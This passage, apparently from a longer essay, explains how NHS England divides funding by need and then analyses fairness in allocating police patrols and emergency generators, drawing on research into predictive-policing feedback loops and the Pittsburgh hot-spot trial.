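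NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) gives the first aim as "equal opportunity of access for equal need". Access here means funding, so an area with 5% of the country's need for care should receive 5% of the budget. The budget is too small to meet all need, but this split should let every area meet the same proportion of its need.

The second aim is to reduce avoidable inequalities in health. The NHS Act 2006 requires NHS England, the body that runs the service, to "have regard to" the need to reduce inequalities in access to services and in the outcomes they achieve, according to the government's *Equalities impact assessment 10 Year Health Plan for England*. This duty does not require equal outcomes or specify how much to spend on reducing inequalities.

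### From death rates to patient records

Until the 1970s, hospital budgets largely followed the previous year's spending, so regions that already had many hospitals, especially around London, continued to get more money. In 1976 a government committee, the Resource Allocation Working Party, proposed a formula based on need. The committee's goal was "equal opportunity of access to health care for people at equal risk". It weighted each region's population by age and sex, and then by death rates, which it used as a proxy for illness. If deaths from a group of diseases were 10% higher than expected from a region's age structure, the region received 10% more for treating those diseases.

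In the 1990s economists at the University of York replaced death rates with a statistical model of hospital use in small areas. Ministers added a second aim, reducing health inequalities, at the end of that decade. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation (ACRA), an independent group of academics, GPs, managers and public health experts, now recommends the target formula. Since 2014/15 it has favoured models that estimate hospital need from anonymised records of individual patients. The formula also uses death rates again, this time to serve the second aim.

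### Calculating an area's target share

For core services, which include hospitals, mental health and community care, the calculation runs as follows.

1. *Population.* NHS England averages the number of patients on GP lists over a year and projects it forward. People who are not on a list do not count.
2. *Need.* Analysts model what each patient's care cost in the past and use the results to predict relative need from age, sex, earlier diagnoses, household type and features of the neighbourhood. In the hospital model, someone aged 85 or over counts ten times as much as someone aged 20 to 24. Hospital care makes up 60% of the need estimate, mental health 14%, community services 11.4%, prescribing 8.7%, maternity 4.1% and some GP services, such as out-of-hours care, 1.8%.
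3. *Local cost.* Staff, land and buildings cost more in some places, particularly London, and ambulances travel further in sparsely populated ones. Areas with higher costs receive more money for the same amount of care.
4. *Avoidable deaths.* Each neighbourhood gets a weight that rises exponentially with its rate of deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have avoided. The population weighted in this way counts for 10.2% of the formula, and the result of step 3 counts for the other 89.8%.
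5. *Special costs.* Eight small, remote hospitals bring their areas extra money, including £20.3 million for St Mary's on the Isle of Wight. Areas also receive help with expensive contracts under which private companies financed hospital buildings.
6. *Share.* The area's weighted population, divided by England's, is its share of the national budget.

Suppose two areas, each with a million patients, share £4 billion. Area A is healthier, but its costs are 5.5% above average, while B's are 4.5% below. Neither has any special costs.

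| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Registered patients | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Weighted for need | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Weighted for need and local cost | 949,500 | 1,050,500 |
| Weighted for avoidable deaths | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Combined, at 89.8% and 10.2% | 913,851 | 1,086,149 |
| Target | £1.83 billion | £2.17 billion |

Without the adjustment for avoidable deaths, A would receive £1.90 billion and B £2.10 billion, so the adjustment moves about £71 million from A to B. NHS England gives avoidable deaths a weight of 5% in its formula for specialised services and 15% in its formula for GP services. In this example those weights would move £35 million and £105 million.

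### Moving actual budgets towards the target

Actual budgets move slowly toward these targets. Each ICB starts from its previous allocation plus a base increase, which averages 2.73% for core services in 2026/27. An ICB more than 3% below target gets an extra half a percentage point each year, and one more than 3% above gets half a point less. For an ICB within 2.5% of its target, the yearly correction is a tenth of the gap.

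These rules cover three years. If nothing else changes, an ICB that starts 5% below target will still be about 3.6% below when they end, and one that starts 2.5% below would need about seven years to close half its gap. NHS England gives two reasons for the slow pace: services need stable funding, and an area can use only so much new money well in a year. It once rejected a faster approach that would have meant real-terms cuts for more than 100 local commissioning groups, the predecessors of ICBs, according to HSJ's *New funding formula approved*. Meanwhile, areas below target continue to receive less than NHS England estimates they need for equal access.

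### Estimating need from past use

The calculation also assumes that people's past use of care reflects their need for it. Suppose areas A and B each need £100 million of care. Patients in A use all £100 million, but a fifth of the need in B goes untreated, so patients there use only £80 million. If officials divide a £180 million budget by past use, A gets £100 million and B gets £80 million, whereas an equal division would give each £90 million. B then has no spare money to find and treat the patients it missed, and officials see the same low use in the next round of data.

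NHS England corrects for part of this circularity. Its models include measures of supply, such as travel time to hospital and waiting times, which analysts set to the national average when they predict need. If people in B use less care because the hospital is far away, this does not lower B's target. The models also predicted lower need for some ethnic minorities than for otherwise similar white British patients. NHS England found no other evidence that their need was lower, treated the difference as unmet need and raised the estimates to the white British level.

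The correction works only for causes that analysts can recognise and measure. If people in B stay away because they distrust doctors or don't know that they are ill, analysts can mistake their absence for good health. Barr and colleagues point out that the problem can arise even without differences in supply. If diabetic patients throughout the country get too little care and cancer patients too much, the formula will underfund areas with a lot of diabetes.

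Service use is hard to interpret in rural areas. ACRA considered adding rurality to the GP formula but decided against it because it could not tell whether rural practices had more work or just worked differently. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *The rural penalty* (2026) summarises a report in which the think tank Policy Exchange warns that a fifth of England risks lower funding and less access to doctors because funding formulas and workforce policy neglect rural conditions. NHS England points to four existing adjustments, including the money for remote hospitals and for community nurses' travel time.

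Barr and colleagues developed four ways to reduce the bias:

- estimate the formula only from areas where spending tracks patients' needs closely (in the least responsive area, spending on the neediest patients was £453 a head lower than expected, and in the most responsive it was £558 higher)
- follow people who move between areas, to separate their own needs from the effect of local supply
- add diagnoses that GPs have recorded to the hospital model
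- estimate undiagnosed illness, partly from people who died of a disease that no doctor had recorded

The last method suggests that missing diagnoses leave between 32% and 41% of the need for care from 11 common conditions unmet in each area. Surprisingly, correcting for this would tend to move money away from deprived areas. This finding is far from settled, because the pattern weakens when survey data replace the model's estimates for depression and anxiety, high blood pressure, and diabetes.

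### Why equal access for equal need can leave health unequal

Even funding based on a perfect estimate of need would not make health equal. Barr and colleagues define a person's need as the cost of all the standard NHS care that could benefit that person. Two people who each require £1,000 of care have equal needs, even if one would benefit much more or comes from a group with a much lower life expectancy. The definition leaves out the baseline outcome and the treatment effect, and equal outcomes depended on both in the Los Angeles housing case.

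Suppose that without health care, 200 people per 100,000 in area A and 300 in area B would die of treatable diseases, and that both areas have enough money to prevent 40% of these deaths. The rates would fall to 120 and 180. The gap would shrink from 100 deaths per 100,000 to 60, but B's rate would still be one and a half times A's. To lower B's rate to 120, the service would have to prevent 60% of these deaths in B, which means funding a larger proportion of need there than in A.

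The formula also does not control how each ICB spends its money, and a surplus of care for some of an ICB's patients can hide a shortage for others. Payments to GP practices follow a separate formula, Carr-Hill, which does not adjust for patients' socioeconomic circumstances, according to Nuffield Trust's *Fairer funding for general practice in England*. An ICB can therefore receive extra money because of its poor neighbourhoods while the practices there get no corresponding increase in their standard payments.

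### Does extra money for deprived areas save lives?

Barr, Bambra and Whitehead examined the second aim in *The impact of NHS resource allocation policy on health inequalities in England 2001-11*, published in the *BMJ* in 2014. NHS budgets grew quickly during that decade, and most in deprived areas. The researchers compared changes in funding across 324 local authorities with changes in amenable mortality, meaning deaths before age 75 that good and timely health care should prevent.

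They estimated that the extra funding narrowed the gap in deaths between deprived and affluent areas by 35 per 100,000 men and 16 per 100,000 women, or about 85% of the total narrowing. They found no significant link between extra funding and deaths in affluent areas. *Levelling up health*, a review of ways to reduce health inequalities, reports their result as a larger absolute improvement per pound of new funding in deprived areas than in affluent ones.

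This was an observational study of areas, so it cannot easily separate the effect of the NHS formula from that of England's wider strategy against health inequalities, which also helped deprived areas until 2010. The same review cites an estimate that by 2012 the life expectancy gap between the most deprived areas and the rest of the country was 1.2 years smaller for men, and 0.6 years smaller for women, than it would have been if earlier trends had continued.

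*Evaluating effects of recent changes in NHS resource allocation policy on inequalities* (Currie, Guzman Castillo and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis for 2007 to 2014, when budgets grew more slowly. It compared each area with itself over time and adjusted for household income and unemployment. In the most deprived fifth of areas, an extra £500 per person was associated with 13 fewer amenable deaths per 100,000 men (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 25). For women, the reduction was 7 and not statistically significant. The gap between the most and least deprived areas shrank by 21 deaths per 100,000 for men and 9 for women. In relative terms, however, the gap for women grew slightly, from 45% to 46%.

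Currie and colleagues credit funding with more than half of the narrowing for men. But funding rose by £499 a head in the most deprived areas and by £471 in the least deprived, a difference of £28. Their conclusion therefore depends much less on deprived areas receiving a larger increase than on each extra pound having a greater effect there.

Two of their checks also cast doubt on whether health care explained the fall in deaths. For men, the link did not hold when they excluded heart disease, and it also appeared for deaths that health care cannot prevent. Currie and colleagues suggest that heart disease may explain this pattern, since the official classification counts half of heart disease deaths as preventable by health care and half as not, but they accept that some unmeasured factor could be responsible.

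Barr and colleagues (2026) used the gap between each area's funding and its target to estimate how funding affects deaths. They estimated that a 1% increase in spending reduced mortality by 0.83% overall, by 0.64% in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and by 0.46% in the least deprived. The effects were largest in the middle groups, but all these figures have wide uncertainty ranges. The method assumes that distance from target affects deaths only through funding. If the formula underestimates an area's need, that area will look overfunded and also have more deaths, which would make money seem less effective than it is.

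Barr and colleagues used these estimates to predict the effects of two of their corrections for unmet need. Estimating the formula without the least responsive quarter of areas would reduce deaths in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods but increase them in every other fifth and in the country as a whole. Correcting for missing diagnoses would reduce deaths overall but increase them in the most deprived neighbourhoods and widen inequality, so a distribution that is fairer under the first aim can work against the second.

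### How large should the inequalities adjustment be?

ACRA has told NHS England that it lacks the evidence to recommend how much money the adjustment for avoidable deaths should redistribute. NHS England has therefore kept the weights at 10.2%, 15% and 5% for 2026/27. It gives GP services the highest weight, 15%, because it expects them to do more about unmet need and inequality than hospitals can.

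Better evidence would solve only part of this problem, because the adjustment has two purposes. One is to make up for need that past use does not reveal, which is part of the first aim. Researchers could in principle estimate the right amount for this, although Barr and colleagues know of no evidence that unmet need has the same geographic pattern as early deaths. The other purpose is to narrow gaps in health. Researchers can estimate how much the gap shrinks for every £10 million moved from A to B, and how many more people die in A as a result, but those estimates cannot determine how many additional deaths in A are acceptable for a given reduction in the gap.

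Ministers have changed the weight before, cutting it from 15% to 10% for 2011/12. HSJ's *Funding formula change boosts South* reports that a ministerial decision to give health inequalities less weight in dividing £85 billion favoured the South over deprived northern areas. Such adjustments are a policy choice in other countries too. *How are population-based funding formulae for healthcare composed?* compares seven formulas and finds that only four explicitly adjust for unmet need. New Zealand and New South Wales in Australia do so by giving extra weight to indigenous and other deprived populations, whose poorer health is well documented.

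The government is reconsidering England's formula. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th June 2025* (2025), it announced that it would ask ACRA how allocations to ICBs could do more to reduce health inequalities, and would commission a review of Carr-Hill. In January 2026 a health minister, Karin Smyth, said she expected ACRA's work to finish by that autumn (Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, 2026). The Carr-Hill review began in October 2025, and any change will need a ministerial decision and consultation with doctors, according to another minister (Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners*, 2026). The government also plans to abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, which would bring these choices closer to ministers.

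### Four meanings of equity in health care

The economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff examine the underlying conflict in *Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care* (1993). They argue that four principles are generally incompatible, however one defines need and access: equal use of care, distribution according to need, equal access, and equal health. They define need as the spending required to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit. Barr and colleagues use a version of this definition limited to standard NHS care.

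An example with two patients shows how the principles can lead to different allocations. Ruth's health is 60 on a scale of 100, and each £1,000 of care adds 10 points, up to £2,000. Tom's health is 30, and each £1,000 adds 5 points, up to £4,000. By Culyer and Wagstaff's definition, his need is twice hers. The budget for both is £3,000.

| Principle | Care for Ruth | Care for Tom | Ruth's health | Tom's health |
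|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use | £1,500 | £1,500 | 75 | 37.5 |
| In proportion to need | £1,000 | £2,000 | 70 | 40 |
| Equal access, if Tom often stays away | £2,000 | £1,000 | 80 | 35 |
| Health as equal as possible | £0 | £3,000 | 60 | 45 |

The third row assumes that both patients face the same price, journey and wait, and that Tom dislikes seeing doctors. Equal access allows many other patterns of use, because it determines only what care the patients can get. The four principles would give the same result if Ruth and Tom started with the same health, responded to treatment in the same way and used the available care equally.

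Culyer and Wagstaff rank equal health first because people seldom want care for its own sake. They want it as a means to health, which is necessary for a flourishing life. On this view, a fair distribution of care is the one that brings health as close to equality as is feasible. The last row of the table shows the weakness of this approach. Compared with an allocation by need, Tom gains only 5 points while Ruth loses 10. If Tom's poor health comes from bad housing or a dangerous job, funding hospitals may also be an expensive way to improve it.

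### Choice, levelling down and priority to the worst off

Julian Le Grand, in *Equity and Choice* (1991), argues that a difference in health is unfair only if it results from constraints that people cannot control. If two people have the same options and information, and only one chooses to smoke, the resulting difference in their health is not unfair. Gavin Mooney, another health economist, also held that the state owes people a fair opportunity and that what they do with it is their choice. He defended equal access because people value health differently, and a health service that insisted on equal use or equal health would have to override patients who prefer to do without treatment.

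This argument is convincing for Tom if he knows what he is refusing. It does not apply to someone with undiagnosed diabetes, who has made no choice about treatment. Barr and colleagues add that many apparent choices depend on the service, since people are less likely to come forward if local care is poor or they find it unacceptable. The argument is also harder to apply to children, because other people make most of the choices that affect their health. Defenders of equal access can accept these cases by defining access as broadly as Levesque and colleagues do, but equal access is then harder to distinguish from equal use.

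Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) sets out a more basic objection to equal outcomes, the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then an illness that reduced Ruth's health to Tom's level would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody gained. Many people find this absurd. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, accepts the implication but denies that it is absurd. In his view, equality is one value among several, so a change can be better in that respect and still much worse overall.

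Parfit describes an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Tom's priority depends on how badly off he is, not on whether anyone else is healthier, so the view gives no reason to want Ruth's health to decline. It does not always favour Tom. Each £1,000 gives him 5 points and Ruth 10, so he should come first only if a point for him counts more than twice as much as one for her. If it counts three times as much, he should receive the whole £3,000, but if it counts one and a half times as much, Ruth should receive her £2,000 first. The priority view does not specify this weight, just as ACRA cannot specify the 10.2%.

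England's adjustment partly resembles the priority view. The weight for a neighbourhood rises steeply with its rate of avoidable deaths, without the cutoffs that make the composite score behind California's pollution map so contentious. But the weight applies to places, so a healthy resident of a neighbourhood with many early deaths brings in as much of this money as a sick one. The weight also does not reflect how much good the money does there. A prioritarian would multiply each expected improvement in health by a weight for the person who receives it. To do that, NHS England would need reliable estimates of the effect of spending in each area.

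## Police patrols and emergency supplies: equal chances for people in need across districts

NHS England can estimate an area's need for care a year ahead because a large population needs a fairly predictable amount. Storms and crimes are harder to predict, so officials have to place generators and police officers before they know who will need them, and an idle generator in one village doesn't help a house without power in the next. Equal opportunity can still guide the division, but here it means that a person in need should have the same chance of getting a generator or an officer in every district.

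In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) built a model around this rule. An agency divides a fixed number of units among districts, and district i, with mᵢ residents, receives vᵢ units. On a given day, cᵢ of its residents are *candidates*, the people the agency wants to reach, and this number varies at random. In disaster relief, candidates are households without power. In policing, the paper's main example, they are people who have committed a crime, and officers reach them by arresting them.

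The *discovery probability* fᵢ is the chance that a candidate in district i receives a unit. An allocation is *α-fair* if

|fᵢ − fⱼ| ≤ α for every pair of districts

At α = 0, candidates in every district must have the same chance, and at α = 1 there is no constraint. At α = 0.1, the chances in any two districts can differ by at most 10 percentage points, such as 40% in one and 50% in the other.

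### How well the units find people

The discovery probability depends on how good the agency is at finding candidates within a district. Elzayn and colleagues compare two extremes.

Under *random discovery*, units go to residents at random, as if officers stopped passers-by without knowing who was carrying a weapon. A candidate's chance of getting one is vᵢ/mᵢ, the number of units per resident. This chance doesn't depend on how many candidates a district has, so fairness requires the same number of units per resident in every district. Equal opportunity and demographic parity then lead to the same split.

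Under *precise discovery*, every unit goes to a candidate until there are no candidates left. The units in district i reach min(vᵢ, cᵢ) people, so when there are fewer units than candidates, each candidate's chance of being reached is vᵢ/cᵢ. Fairness now depends on how many candidates each district has.

The table applies both models to the earlier example of 200 places for districts A and B. Each district has 1,000 residents, with 100 people in need in A and 300 in B.

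| Units in A and B | Random discovery: chances | Random discovery: people reached | Precise discovery: chances | Precise discovery: people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10% and 10% | 40 | 100% and 33% | 200 |
| 50 and 150 | 5% and 15% | 50 | 50% and 50% | 200 |
| 0 and 200 | 0% and 20% | 60 | 0% and 67% | 200 |

An even split is fair under random discovery but not under precise discovery. In this example, requiring fairness doesn't reduce the number of people reached if discovery is precise, but it reduces the number from 60 to 40 if discovery is random. The ratio of these two numbers, 1.5, is called the price of fairness. Elzayn and colleagues prove that with random discovery and districts of equal size, this ratio can be as high as the number of districts. This happens when all the candidates live in one district and fairness requires spreading the units over every district.

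Real police officers fall between the extremes, and they may identify offenders more reliably in some districts than in others. Elzayn and colleagues leave both complications for later work.

### Two villages and two generators

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, study precise discovery and begin with an example of two villages on a stormy coast. Each week has a 40% chance of a storm that cuts power to two houses in village A, and a 70% chance of one that cuts power to three houses in village B. Otherwise, nobody in that village loses power. A planning committee has two generators, each able to power one house, and cannot move them after a storm strikes.

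On average, 0.8 houses a week need a generator in village A (0.4 × 2) and 2.1 in village B (0.7 × 3). The chance that a house in need gets one is the average number of houses served in its village divided by the average number in need.

| Generators in A and B | Houses served in A | Houses served in B | Total | Chance of help in A | Chance of help in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4/2.1 = 0.67 |
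| 1 and 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 0.7/2.1 = 0.33 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | 0 |

Putting both generators in B gives the highest utilisation, but no house in A gets help. Putting one in each village gives the smallest gap in chances, 0.17, but helps 0.3 fewer houses a week. The price of fairness is 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27.

The committee could do better by rotating the generators. If A has one generator in four weeks out of five and B has both in the fifth week, every house that loses power has the same 40% chance of help. The generators then serve an average of 1.16 houses a week, more than under the fixed split.

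Even when houses that lose power have the same chance of getting a generator in both villages, outcomes can differ. Suppose each village has ten houses. Under the rotation, an average of 4.8% of houses in A and 12.6% in B lose power in a storm and get no generator. To make these figures equal, the committee would have to put both generators in B in ten weeks out of eleven, and one in each village in the remaining week. About 7.6% of houses in each village would then go without power, but a house that lost power would have a 5% chance of help in A and a 64% chance in B. With five generators, both chances and outcomes would be equal, since every house that lost power would get one.

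Elzayn and colleagues define the chance of help as the average of the shares of candidates served in each period, whereas Donahue and Kleinberg divide total service by total need. Suppose a village has one generator, and one house needs it in half of all weeks while nine houses need it in the other half. The average of the weekly shares, 100% and 11%, is 56%. But the generator serves one house a week out of an average of five in need, which is 20%. Nine out of ten outages happen in the bad weeks, so 20% is the chance that matters to a household. Donahue and Kleinberg's definition is therefore better for judging whether people in need are treated equally. The two definitions agree for villages A and B if one ignores weeks without outages, because every storm in a given village affects the same number of houses.

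### How much equal chances can cost

For units that officials cannot divide, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the price of fairness has no upper limit, even if large differences in chances are acceptable. Suppose 101 districts have one person in need each, another district has two, and the agency has 100 units. Chances may differ between districts by at most α = 0.5. Some districts must go without, so no district's chance may exceed 50%. A single unit would raise the chance in a one-person district to 100%, so the agency can send only one unit, to the district with two people, and must leave the other 99 unused. It serves one person instead of 100, and with more districts and units this ratio can grow without limit.

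A lottery avoids this result. If the agency draws 100 of the 103 people in need at random, each has a 97% chance of help and no unit goes to waste. A lottery is mathematically equivalent to dividing the units, so the price of fairness is at most 1/α. The proof starts from the allocation with the highest utilisation. Wherever the chance of help exceeds α, the agency cuts supply until the chance is exactly α. All chances then lie between 0 and α, so the allocation is α-fair, and each district still serves at least a fraction α of the people it served before. This guarantee is weak because, with α = 0.1, the agency could still lose 90% of its utilisation.

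Requiring exactly equal chances can reduce the number of people served by an arbitrarily large factor, even when units are divisible. Suppose ten people in A all need help in the same half of weeks, and 100 people in B all need it in the same one week out of 20. Average need is five people a week in both districts. If the agency sends all ten of its units to A, it serves five people a week on average. Equal chances require about 0.9 units in A and 9.1 in B, where they sit idle in 19 weeks out of 20. The agency then serves only 0.9 people a week on average, so sending everything to A serves 5.5 times as many people. The difference comes from the timing of need, which average need rates don't show.

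The price of fairness is much lower for some common patterns of need. An extra unit in a district is useful only if need exceeds the supply already there. An agency therefore achieves the highest utilisation by making the probability of running out the same in every district, since otherwise it could increase utilisation by moving a unit to a district more likely to run out. If the districts' distributions of need have the same shape and differ only in scale, equal probabilities of running out mean that every district holds the same multiple of its average need. People in need then have the same chance of help in every district, so fairness doesn't reduce utilisation and its price is exactly 1.

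Exponential distributions have this property. If average need is 10 in one district and 30 in another, the best way to divide 40 units is 10 and 30, and people in need in either district have a 63% chance of getting help. Weibull distributions, a more flexible family, also have this property as long as the districts share a shape parameter.

Power-law distributions, in which extreme events are relatively common, can differ in shape, so the fairest allocation may not be the most useful one. But the fair allocation still gives the district with the heaviest tail at least an equal share of the supply, which limits the loss. For h districts, the price of fairness is at most h × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h), or 3 for two districts and 5.5 for three, whatever the budget or tolerance. The actual values Donahue and Kleinberg calculated for such distributions were often around 1.1.

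### Why few patrols produce few recorded crimes

All these calculations assume that the agency knows how need varies in each district, but police departments often learn about crime from their own patrols. In the precise model, if ten officers make seven arrests in a day, the department knows that there were exactly seven crimes. If they make ten arrests, there may have been ten crimes or sixty. Statisticians call the second observation *censored* because it gives only a minimum.

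A department that treats arrests as a count of crimes can create a feedback loop. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model it with an urn:

1. The urn starts with some red balls for recorded crimes in district A and some black balls for those in B.
2. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching district.
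3. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of that colour.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the officer's long-run division of time depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every division is equally likely, so no one can tell from the records that the districts have the same crime rate. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would mean sending 52% of patrols to B.

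Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since they enter the records whether or not an officer is present. If reports match true crime rates and have the same weight as police discoveries, A gets 46% of patrols in this example under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 48%. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, however, A gets 18% instead of 25%. Residents of some districts also report less than others, which creates a separate bias. Ensign and colleagues show that giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled districts, where officers had more opportunities to make them, can remove the loop.

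Allocating patrols in proportion to crime does not always give offenders in different districts equal chances of being caught. Suppose district A has ten crimes every day, while district B has 20 every other day and none in between. Average daily crime is the same, so each district gets ten officers. Under precise discovery, where each officer catches one offender a day if there are enough to catch, the officers catch everyone in A but only half of the offenders in B.

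The best-known evidence of a feedback loop comes from a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby, to 2010 reports of drug crime in Oakland, California (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates (The Markup, 2021). When the simulated officers found extra crime in the places they visited, the algorithm recommended those places even more strongly. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, points out that this feedback does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even data that represent crime accurately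 at the start become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols.

PredPol's founders replied with a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler describe in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* The algorithm chose where to patrol on some days, and human analysts chose on others. Arrest rates by race did not differ significantly between the two, so the software was no worse than the analysts on this measure. However, the analysts' choices may have been biased too.

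*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing in Baltimore with the older practice of patrolling places with many past crimes. Both created feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias was towards extra patrols in white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. Because bias can grow at different rates, a test on a single date can give a misleading comparison. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating such systems over time, instead measures how much the disparity between districts increases.

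### Learning how much crime there is

Elzayn and colleagues ask whether a department can learn a fair allocation from censored data. It can, but without assumptions about how crime varies, a department that wants to guarantee near-perfect equality must at some point send each district at least one unit for every two residents, and do so on many days.

The proof compares two districts that have the same pattern of crime on almost every day. On rare days, just under half the residents of one district are candidates, while all the residents of the other are. Only a huge deployment on one of those days could reveal the difference. This result applies to very strict tolerances, under 0.05 percentage points for a district of 1,000 people, and to patterns of crime that no real city has.

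The department can avoid such deployments if daily crime in each district follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The average then determines the whole distribution. Suppose ten officers patrol a district and can make at most ten arrests a day. They will make fewer than ten on 46% of days if the district averages ten crimes a day, but on only 0.5% of days if it averages 20. The department can therefore use the share of days with fewer than ten arrests to estimate how much crime the officers are missing.

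Elzayn and colleagues' algorithm uses this information as follows:

1. On the first day, divide the officers evenly.
2. Record the arrests in each district. If every officer made one, treat the total as a minimum.
3. Find the average crime rate that best explains each district's record so far.
4. Calculate the fair allocation that would catch the most offenders at those rates, and use it the next day. If it leaves a district with no officers, repeat the previous day's allocation so that data keep coming in from everywhere.

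The algorithm's estimates provably approach the true averages, and its allocation provably approaches the best fair one. It escapes the feedback loop because it never counts a lack of arrests in a district without officers as a lack of crime. But the proof also requires precise discovery in every district and a pattern of crime that stays the same over time and does not respond to patrols. If officers in one district miss offenders, the algorithm will underestimate crime there.

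Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016. The daily average ranged from 7.4 crimes in District 5 to 43.5 in District 15, and Poisson distributions fit the daily counts well. In the simulation, each officer could catch at most one offender a day.

With 500 officers and a tolerance of five percentage points, the algorithm settled on the best fair allocation for its Poisson approximation well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. The number of arrests reached its target sooner than fairness did. The algorithm underestimated crime in every district, but its estimates correlated at 0.9975 with the best-fitting averages, so it captured the districts' relative needs almost correctly.

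The city could also limit the gap between districts without losing arrests. With 400 officers, this was possible when districts' chances of an arrest were allowed to differ by four percentage points. With 50 officers, the tolerance had to be ten points, which is a weak guarantee. The city averaged about 564 reported crimes a day, so 50 officers could catch only about one offender in ten. A ten-point tolerance would therefore allow one district to have almost no chance of an arrest while another had the city's average. When units are very scarce, the ratio between districts' chances would be a more meaningful test than the difference.

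The simulation also treated reported crimes as the true number of crimes. It therefore shows that the algorithm can recover from censored data, but not whether the resulting patrols would be fair in a city where many crimes go unreported.

### Whether a patrol is a benefit

Elzayn and colleagues intend their definition to cover both things people want, such as a generator during a power cut, and things they usually don't, such as being arrested. For arrests, it requires that people who commit the same crime in different districts face the same chance of being caught. This requirement addresses a real grievance. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, cite figures showing that police arrested African Americans for marijuana possession 3.73 times as often as white people between 2001 and 2010, although the two groups used marijuana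 at about the same rate.

The definition ignores people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of residents in district A and 30% in district B carry an illegal weapon, and that in both districts the same share of stops find a weapon and police catch the same share of offenders. By Chouldechova's identity, officers are then almost four times as likely to stop an innocent person in B, even though the definition is met.

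More supply resolves this conflict for generators, but not for police stops. Doubling the number of stops at the same accuracy would also double the gap in burden between innocent residents of A and B. Greater accuracy helps, and if officers stopped only offenders, no innocent person in either district would bear that burden.

For residents who want protection, a patrol is a benefit, and the people in need are potential victims. A department could compare how quickly officers respond to calls or how much crime they prevent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) compares response times in a simulated city where incidents are ten times as likely in one small area as in the rest. A patrol policy trained to balance coverage reduced the difference in response times between the areas. Overall response was also faster than under a simple rule-based policy.

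The same neighbourhood can have too many police stops and too little protection. After Freddie Gray died in 2015 from injuries sustained in police custody, protesters in Baltimore objected to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests, but also to slow responses when residents called for help, according to Semsar and colleagues. Counting officers per district would not reveal this problem. A department needs at least two measures, one for protection and one for the burden on innocent people. The example of A and B shows that equality on one can produce inequality on the other.

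*Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the debate about racial bias in forecasts has neglected how policing distributes benefits and burdens, and whether people consent to it. A perfectly accurate forecast would not settle either question. If residents of B would prefer fewer stops even if that meant more crime, an equal chance of arrest is a poor reason to overrule them. But residents may disagree, and a victim of violence in B has a strong claim to protection even if most neighbours want the police to stay away.

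### Spreading patrols across Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested whether patrols could protect people over a wider area without many arrests. They divided Pittsburgh into squares 500 feet on a side and worked with the city's police to patrol 36 of them at a time, about 0.5% of the city's area. Half were *chronic* hot spots, where serious violent crime had been highest over the previous year. The rest were *temporary* hot spots, where a neural network predicted a rise above the usual level.

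The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar amounts of past violence. A random draw decided which half received the extra patrols first, and the halves then alternated every week from November 2017 to November 2018. Each week, the researchers also predicted hot spots in the other half for comparison, but did not tell the police about them. Officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each targeted hot spot, under a policy of talking to residents and avoiding aggressive enforcement.

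| | Chronic hot spots | Temporary hot spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the city covered during the year | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Patrols per targeted hot spot per week | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| Serious violent crimes prevented | 19 | 5 |
| Reduction compared with untargeted hot spots | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Overall, the targeted hot spots had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults, a reduction of 25.3%. The number of African American and other non-white victims fell by 39.7%. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares, where it may have fallen slightly. Foot patrols accounted for the effect, and car patrols had no significant benefit. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that the patrols saved victims and society $3.4 million and cost less than $300,000.

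Officers made only four arrests during or within 30 minutes of more than 24,000 patrols. The program also had some protection against feedback loops because it predicted serious violence, which people usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. By contrast, police mostly discover drug possession by looking for it.

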